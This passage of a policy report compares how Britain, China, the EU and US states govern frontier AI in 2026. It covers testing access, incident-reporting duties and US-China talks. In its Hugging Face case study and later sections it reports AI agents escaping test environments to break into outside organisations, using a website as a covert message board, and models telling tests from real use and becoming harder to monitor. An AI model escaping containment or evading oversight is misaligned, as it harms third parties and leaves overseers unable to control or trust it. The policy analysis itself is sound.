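| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | Not tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | White House asked the companies to wait for US tests |

The institute could do little about this except tell Parliament, ask again and keep testing other companies' models. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can presumably test it as any customer could, but the public safeguards make it harder to measure what the model could do without them. It could not do even that with Mythos 5.1, because no British organisation could use the model.

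The institute's relationship with Anthropic survived. On 23 October the institute published a further report on its July incident, and Anthropic published its own assessment alongside it. This suggests that the company had not simply lost interest in working with the institute, which makes American pressure a more likely explanation for the refusal.

Access seems to have broken down because one government had more influence over the companies than the other. A difference in legal form cannot explain the breakdown, since both governments relied on voluntary testing.

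### The argument for a statute

An early version of Labour's planned AI bill would have required companies to submit models to the institute for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025 to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. The law firm Lewis Silkin calls this kind of restraint the "Washington effect" in Davé (2026), *AI Report Card Update!*.

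The summer's incidents revived the idea of a law. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what duties companies had to report incidents.

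On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal framework "patchy and confused". It wanted an AI law covering the whole life of a system, an independent oversight body and a statutory basis for the institute. OpenAI also supports AI-specific rules and a central role for the institute, according to Mondaq. A developer that already submits its models for testing has little to lose from such a law and might welcome the same duty on its rivals. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* complains that the deadline for the government to answer the committee has passed without any commitments.

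A statute could also define the institute's duties to Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, protested that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and received no confirmed response until September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

The Mythos 5.1 case exposed the limits of voluntary testing, as Mondaq's lawyers argue, but a British law would probably not have secured that model for testing. A duty on companies that sell models in Britain would not have applied, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there.

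A law would have more effect on a model with British customers. A company facing a legal duty in London and an informal request from Washington would have a good reason to refuse the request. It could also satisfy both governments by delaying its British release until the Americans had finished, though British users would have to wait longer. If Washington replaced the request with an export-control order like the one in June, the company might have to leave the British market. Britain's bargaining power would then depend on how much revenue the company would lose there, and the British market is much smaller than the American one.

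### International agreement first

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has concentrated on an international agreement. In July 2025, before he took office, a minister had already written to a member of the House of Lords that domestic legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security" (Twycross, 2025).

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU. NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reported that he promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

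On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 compact on AI, and set out principles that included human control, transparency and independent verification of development. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord* describes a letter from the institute that he cited as evidence. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

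Burnham hopes that leaders will ratify the agreement at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles*. He accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. This is awkward for a government with no frontier bill before Parliament, because an agreement reached in Manchester would leave little time to pass a British law before 2028.

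### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December King Charles hosted technology leaders at Buckingham Palace for the publication of ten principles on AI. The principles grew out of a September meeting at Dumfries House, the Scottish home of the King's Foundation. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between Britain, the United States and Europe, drafted them with companies, officials and academics. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories.

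The principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control. They also call for caution in building advanced technology and for human accountability where the risks are highest. Much of the rest concerns wider social aims, which UA.News' *Giganci technologiczni uzgodnili 10 zasad rozwoju AI* lists as service to people and the environment, a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, dignified work and access to education.

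LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They appear to be only a pledge, and a vaguer one than the Seoul commitments of 2024. It would be hard for a company or an outsider to prove whether the company had kept a promise to be prudent. Even the White House Accord now has deadlines. LaCasse reports that signatories are due to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by the end of January 2027, though the consequences of missing these deadlines are unknown.

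James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, called the principles "the beginning not the end of the AI story" in LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*. The principles may help Burnham by committing the main American developers to human control before the G20 talks start. But they give negotiators little help with the difficult questions in those talks, which will be who checks the companies and what happens when one fails a check.

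### A broker without a law

Britain's case for leading the talks rests partly on not being one of the main competitors. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that Britain does not lead the world in AI as the United States and China do, but has a voice and a history of taking part in such discussions. The lack of a law may help, since Britain has no rulebook to defend against American complaints or to ask other countries to copy.

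Britain can also offer partners useful cooperation without legislation. In October 2026 it renewed an agreement on AI security with Canada, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The two countries will share sensitive reports through intelligence channels, explore joint evaluations and work on compatible standards that could help them recognise each other's security practices. Britain has a similar partnership with Australia, and DSIT (2026), the British technology department, says the institute shares its methods through an international network of such bodies. The EU seems willing to work with Britain on the same basis. Mondaq reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, named Britain and Canada in September as possible partners on model evaluation.

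All of this depends on the institute's continued access to the models. It can share testing methods with anyone, but it can share results only for models that developers have let it test. Washington showed in September that it could interrupt this access with a request, in the same week that Burnham was in New York promoting the institute. Britain had put off its own bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration, but this did not protect its access. Washington might have treated Britain more harshly if it had passed binding rules, but there is little evidence that restraint brings influence.

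The lack of a law matters more for the compact that Burnham wants. Independent verification requires the power to inspect developers against their wishes. Britain currently cannot promise to do that even for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. It could pass a law after signing, but until then it would be asking other countries to accept checks that it, unlike the EU, does not impose at home.

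The strongest reason to wait is that a detailed British rulebook might conflict with whatever the G20 agrees. A narrow law would be much less likely to do so. It could require companies that sell frontier models in Britain to let the institute test those models and to report serious incidents, while leaving limits on training or release to the negotiations. Most leading developers already accept much of this in the EU or in American states. Parliament could pass such a law before the Manchester summit, giving Britain a working example of verification to show the other G20 members.

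## China: binding rules for public services, softer guidance on catastrophic risk

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect. A company there cannot release a chatbot to the public as freely as it could in Britain or the United States. But the rules apply mainly to public services and the content they produce. Chinese developers work mostly under official guidance and their own promises on the dangers that frontier-safety talks focus on, such as biological weapons and loss of control.

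### Passing the test before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials apply this rule to most public chatbots, and in practice companies wait for clearance before launching. This process is closer to licensing than anything in the EU's rules for models or in American state law.

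However, only services offered to the public need this clearance. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model, test it and let its own staff use it without an assessment under these rules. The break-ins by American models in the summer of 2026 happened during this kind of internal training, testing or use.

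A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks that assessors look for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes inciting subversion of state power and harming national unity. Assessors put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

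These pass marks may be adequate for offensive text, but they would be far too low for weapons. If each forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The document also asked providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

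### Labels, networks and artificial companions

China has added further rules one use at a time, an approach that the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* calls "small steps". Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. The rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a personality and form emotional ties with users. The December 2025 draft of these rules would have required providers to remind users every two hours that they were talking to a machine, and to bring in a human when a user threatened suicide.

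The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is broader. Its article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. Regulators could build on it later, but it does not itself specify what developers must test or when they must stop.

None of these texts requires developers to test whether a model could help build a weapon, attack a network or escape human control. The Turku analysis warns that the step-by-step method may leave gaps when new applications appear before rules that cover them. The gap is wider for frontier models, because a model can become dangerous before it has any public application.

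### Guidance on catastrophic risk

A Chinese national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised version covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends grading risks by severity but has no penalties.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models adversarially and protect their data and infrastructure. Many of these promises resemble the Seoul commitments of the same year, which one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, had signed.

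The most detailed Chinese text on severe risk is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets two thresholds for each danger, a "yellow line" and a "red line". Below the yellow line, a developer may deploy a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, it should add safeguards and restrict access, and above the red line it should suspend development or deployment. The structure is close to that of American safety frameworks, but companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have no duty to adopt it.

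Companies may take guidance more seriously in China than they would in Britain, because they need the regulator's clearance for their next chatbot. The United States has used the same kind of leverage, as when OpenAI limited a release in June 2026 at the government's request. But informal pressure leaves little public evidence, so a foreign government cannot tell whether Chinese companies follow the guidance on severe risks or only the rules on content.

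### What Chinese developers test and publish

Chinese developers have published little about how they test for catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Of the seven companies in the summer 2025 edition, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. DeepSeek and Zhipu received an F overall. In the winter edition, both rose to a D, the same grade as Meta and xAI, and Alibaba received a D minus.

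The index mostly measures disclosure, which puts Chinese firms at a disadvantage. They answer to a Chinese regulator, so they have less reason to publish policies for outsiders, and they may run tests that nobody abroad sees. Their low grades are therefore stronger evidence that foreigners cannot check their testing than that they do none. Meta's and xAI's grades also show that the divide is only partly national.

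DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, largely covering harmful content and resistance to jailbreaks. The company rated the model moderately safe on its own, comparable to an earlier OpenAI model, and safer when combined with a separate risk-control system that screens requests and answers.

Outside testers have filled some of the gap. In a July 2025 technical report, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models against its own thresholds and found none above a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American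 models it tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but anyone with the model could repeat the test.

These results are about a year old, and the models have changed since. In November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the American lead in AI, and the article gives no evidence for the claim. Newer tests might not settle the question either, because Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

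### When the model leaves the service

Many of the leading models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are open-weight, so rules on services largely do not apply to them. If a company in China runs a downloaded model as a public chatbot, the company must pass the assessment. But a user in Brazil who runs the same model on a private server does not deal with any Chinese regulator, and neither does a criminal in China who runs it at home.

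The public service's protections may not extend to downloaded copies of a model. DeepSeek's risk-control system runs on the company's servers, so a person who downloads R1 gets only the less safe version. Users can also retrain an open model not to refuse requests. Regulators would have to address these risks before a model is published, but China's service rules contain no general duty to test for dangerous capabilities at that stage.

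American review doesn't fill this gap because the White House framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. The EU's strictest duties cover open models in the systemic-risk class, but they would be harder to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou than against one with offices in Dublin. Checking models before release may therefore be the most useful thing China could do for other countries, since it would protect everyone who might be exposed to the downloaded model.

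### The agreement of September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on 25 September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits and that the next exchange would be in November, but their accounts differed on other points.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
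|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Terminology | The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Talks before November | Bessent described the dialogue as new in November | The first dialogue took place in September |
| Wider purpose | Managing risks between the two countries | Also a path to global governance, with the UN at its centre |

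Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) gives the White House version, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on the wording. The dispute over the name is minor, but it shows that the White House was willing to announce Chinese agreement that Beijing had not confirmed.

China's commerce ministry said China and the US held their first AI dialogue during trade talks shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's phrase "next exchange" fits that account better than the reports that called the November meeting the first.

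The difference over the purpose of the talks matters more. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two governments can talk without settling this, but China may expect the talks to lead to a wider agreement that Washington does not want.

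The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. The understanding is at most oral, and it does not define a major military decision.

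It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due by November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing through the trade mechanism. On 24 November an essay in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the meeting as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of it. The leaders touched on AI in Shenzhen, but their hour-long conversation also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, so it was a poor substitute for a technical meeting.

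The link to trade talks gives the dialogue senior leaders, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, and a regular place on the calendar, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days later. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

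### What the two governments can exchange

Governments can warn each other about an AI incident without agreeing on much domestic law. Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. A prompt call from Washington would give Beijing another explanation to check, whatever rules applied to the company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that neither government currently has a clear way to assure the other that such an incident was not an attack.

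The US and China still need to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give earlier warning but also produce more calls about minor events, and each call would reveal something about a company's most advanced models.

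Triolo also argued that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The legal form of oversight matters here, because the US federal government would depend on voluntary reports or on what California passes on, while China has required most network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. But China's rule was written for damage to networks, and might not cover an incident in which a model escaped its test environment without damaging a network.

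A channel could begin before these gaps are closed, because a government can share what it already knows. It would be less reliable, since the other side could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened, that the company had not told its government, or that officials had chosen not to share the information. A reporting law would remove only the possibility that the company had not told its government.

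Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, called for firmer terms in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that China and the United States first agree on what makes a risk serious, then set deadlines for warnings, list the information to share and attach consequences to a failure to report. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as suggesting that his state could try out cooperation before Washington does.

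Exchanging test methods is harder because of secrecy. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also reported that Bessent expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They could do this without adopting each other's rules. China's content tests would be of little use to American officials, but the Shanghai laboratory's thresholds for cyber and biological risk cover the same risks as American evaluations. However, a good test for cyberattack skills can also help a rival train a model to pass it, and the American benchmark is classified.

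In the Caixin essay, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri goes further and proposes that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. This would start to align domestic rules and address open-weight models directly, but it is also the proposal least likely to succeed soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

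Scientists from both countries have worked together more easily. China nominated a member of the expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues on their report, and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for governments with opposed policies to take part.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

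China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. The organization will be an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai.

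The organization's stated aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's description mentions no power to inspect developers, limit models or collect incident reports. Xi presented the organization as an answer to calls from the Global South, and it seems better suited to spreading access to AI than to verifying safety. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the body a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

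The signatories became founding members, but it appears that no ratifications have been announced, nor has the start of the organization's work. Its influence on frontier safety will depend heavily on who joins. Apart from China, none of the countries Xinhua named has a frontier developer, and Trump's opposition to global regulation makes American membership unlikely. China could still use the organization to set expectations for its own companies, for instance by asking members to accept open models only if they have passed a common test for severe risks. Many members are likely to use Chinese models, so they would have a direct interest in such a test.

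## One developer under several rulebooks: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI is based in California, sells its models in the EU and lets American and British officials test them. The breach is therefore a good case for studying one developer's obligations to several governments over the same event.

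OpenAI began the test on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes. LaPresse's *Usa, OpenAI denuncia incidente “senza precedenti”* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI.

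The agents ran on two models, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had put on general release on 9 July. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

### Who had to be told, and by when

The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents under the AI Act. According to CSIS, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI had until 25 July to report a cybersecurity breach.

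OpenAI met this deadline comfortably. The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo quotes an official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. OpenAI therefore notified the Commission within about a day of identifying its agents.

California's SB 53 was the only state law in force at the time. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines such an incident narrowly, as one of four things:

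- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

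The Hugging Face breach does not appear to have hurt anyone or caused damage on anything like this scale. Only the fourth definition might fit, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only got past its barriers. The New York and Illinois laws closely follow California's definitions, so their deadlines might not have applied either, even if the laws had been in force.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Last day, counted from 20 July | Did the breach qualify? |
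|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and code | AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Yes, if the Act covers the models |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 4 August | Doubtful |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 23 July | Doubtful |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours in the enacted text, though CSIS lists 15 days | 23 July, or 4 August on the 15-day figure | Doubtful |
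| Federal AI arrangements | No published recipient | None published | None | No published duty |
| United Kingdom | Nobody under AI law | None | None | No duty under AI law |

The table covers only rules written for AI. Ordinary laws on computer crime and data breaches may have applied too.

The US federal government and the UK had to rely on OpenAI to tell them about the breach voluntarily. Neither the federal testing agreements nor the June executive order sets a published deadline for reporting an incident during a developer's own tests.

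OpenAI therefore faced only one deadline in July that clearly fitted the harm its agents had caused. Most of the rules had gaps, whereas the usual complaint about fragmentation is that companies have too many rules to follow. California's law can apply to an unreleased model, but only if the harm is much graver than it was here. The EU's rules, which cover ordinary cybersecurity breaches, may not apply to unreleased models; the question is disputed.

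### Whether EU duties reach a model under test

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the Act therefore generally does not cover internal research models or pre-market tests, and may not cover incidents in controlled test environments. The EU's separate law on online platforms would not necessarily cover these cases either, because it applies only in a limited way to models that are internal systems rather than part of a regulated service.

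The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system outside a laboratory, for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the rules. Although the agent broke into a real company, that definition fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape.

In October, a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico offered another interpretation. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official considered the Hugging Face breach such a case.

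The Act's text partly supports this view. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A duty to address development risks would achieve little if it began only after development ended. But the duty falls on providers, and the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. A company could reasonably argue that it must consider development risks only when it releases a model, and that it has no obligations to the Commission for a model it doesn't release.

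OpenAI would struggle to use this defence for the Hugging Face breach because the exclusion covers testing before a model's release, and these agents attacked at least two days after GPT-5.6 Sol was released. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the EU would have had a much weaker claim to a report, although the harm to Hugging Face could have been the same.

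No court has ruled on the point. OpenAI's notification does not settle it, since a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it was required to.

Even if courts accepted the Commission's interpretation, it would also leave a large gap. If the Act applies only after an escape, the AI Office can demand a report but cannot require the developer to contain the model properly beforehand. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission did ask about security in its first requests for information, including the environments in which models run. Officials can justify such questions for models already on the market, which developers continue to test. They have less basis for asking about the next model, which is likely to be more dangerous.

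An amendment could close part of this gap without subjecting every experiment to the Act. It could require a report whenever a model's actions harm somebody outside the company, even if the company has not released the model. California's duties already apply to developers once they have trained a large enough model, whether or not they release it. A rule combining California's coverage of unreleased models with the EU's lower threshold of harm would clearly have covered the July breach.

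### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face was less typical of its reporting than it first appeared. In September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

The other concerned RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesman said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

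These cases do not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. A developer also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. But if the independent researchers were right about RubyGems, the AI Office missed a possible warning two months before the Hugging Face attack. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting.

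OpenAI was also slow to inform a government outside the EU. It learned in August of an intrusion into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. That was a delay of at least ten days, twice the five days the code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Australia does not appear to have had a comparable deadline for frontier developers.

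OpenAI moved quickly in Europe, where the law required it to, and slowly in Australia, where nothing did, but the law may not explain the difference. Hugging Face had already announced that somebody had attacked it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. The RubyGems case also shows that a legal duty in the EU did not guarantee a report. The comparison is better evidence for having a deadline, which Australian officials could have pointed to when they asked OpenAI why it had waited.

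A report to the AI Office might not have helped Australia either, because the Commission is limited in what it can pass to foreign regulators.

### The November 2026 questions

The Commission spent the autumn trying to establish what had happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. On 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the Commission documents. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

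Reports differ on the date of the first requests. Mondaq puts them on 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported three days earlier that the Commission had already begun using its new powers. Those requests concerned companies' general practices. The Commission sent its questions about particular incidents on 6 November, and only to OpenAI and Anthropic.

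Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the November questions were meant to find out how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Officials had received reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned about some cases from the press. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

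According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It asked too about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, a law requiring companies to report incidents will catch a falling share of them, even if every company obeys it.

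Virkkunen's account counts against the argument that binding duties give a government good information. The EU had the strongest reporting duty of any government in the table, and its regulator still had to ask how many incidents there were. But the duty did give officials a legal basis for asking again when the first answers were inadequate, an important advantage over officials in London, who could only have repeated a request.

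The Commission may also struggle to get a full picture from these two companies alone. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel in October that there had also been loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. The agents had attacked sites in Europe, Australia and the United States. Each government knows mainly what happened in its own jurisdiction unless a developer or another government tells it more.

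The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July, because its power to do so began on 2 August. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a European association of small technology firms that called the timing an "uncomfortable coincidence" and complained about Europe's silence.

### Which companies and harms the rules cover

Even before an incident, a developer can fall under one rulebook but not another. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $200 million that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's strictest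 duties but none of the states' main ones.

CSIS compared the EU and state thresholds using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold would cover about 18 models and the states' threshold only three. The count is rough because developers often do not publish their training compute and newer models have appeared since.

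The thresholds differ in size but do not conflict. Any model large enough to fall under the state laws also exceeds the EU's presumption threshold, so a developer that sells worldwide can prepare for the EU's duties and then add what the states require. Complying with conflicting thresholds would be much more expensive.

The risks and harms also differ:

| | EU Act and code | California, New York and Illinois |
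|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human control, and loss of control |
| Harm that counts | Includes one death, a serious cybersecurity breach, disrupted infrastructure, and harm to rights, property or the environment | Mainly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
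| Smaller models | The Commission can designate them | Developers below the compute threshold are outside the laws |

These differences matter to a government that wants to exchange incident reports. Suppose an AI agent shut down a German hospital's computers for a day and nobody died. The AI Office could expect a report within two days if this counted as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, while California might receive nothing. Europe would then seem to have more incidents, even if the same models behaved identically in both places. The two offices would need a common definition of an incident before they could usefully compare their totals.

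### Why the rules look alike

Despite these differences, CSIS compared nine frameworks and found broad agreement on how to govern a frontier model. All nine share four measures, including a safety framework and steps to reduce risk. Eight also include security measures for the model, and most call for whistleblower protection. The frameworks differ mainly in what they cover, including how large a model must be, which risks count and whether duties extend beyond developers.

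The agreement among the nine frameworks is somewhat less impressive than it sounds. Six are American state bills, including California's vetoed SB 1047, and several of these borrow from one another. The others are the EU code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. The four shared measures, which CSIS itself calls a minimum common denominator, are also general enough that companies had already adopted many of them voluntarily.

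As with the state laws, CSIS attributes the similarity to shared authorship more than to a Brussels effect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations while the EU was still negotiating its chapter on general-purpose models. State legislators also coordinated with one another, and some philanthropic funders supported groups that worked on both the EU code and the state bills.

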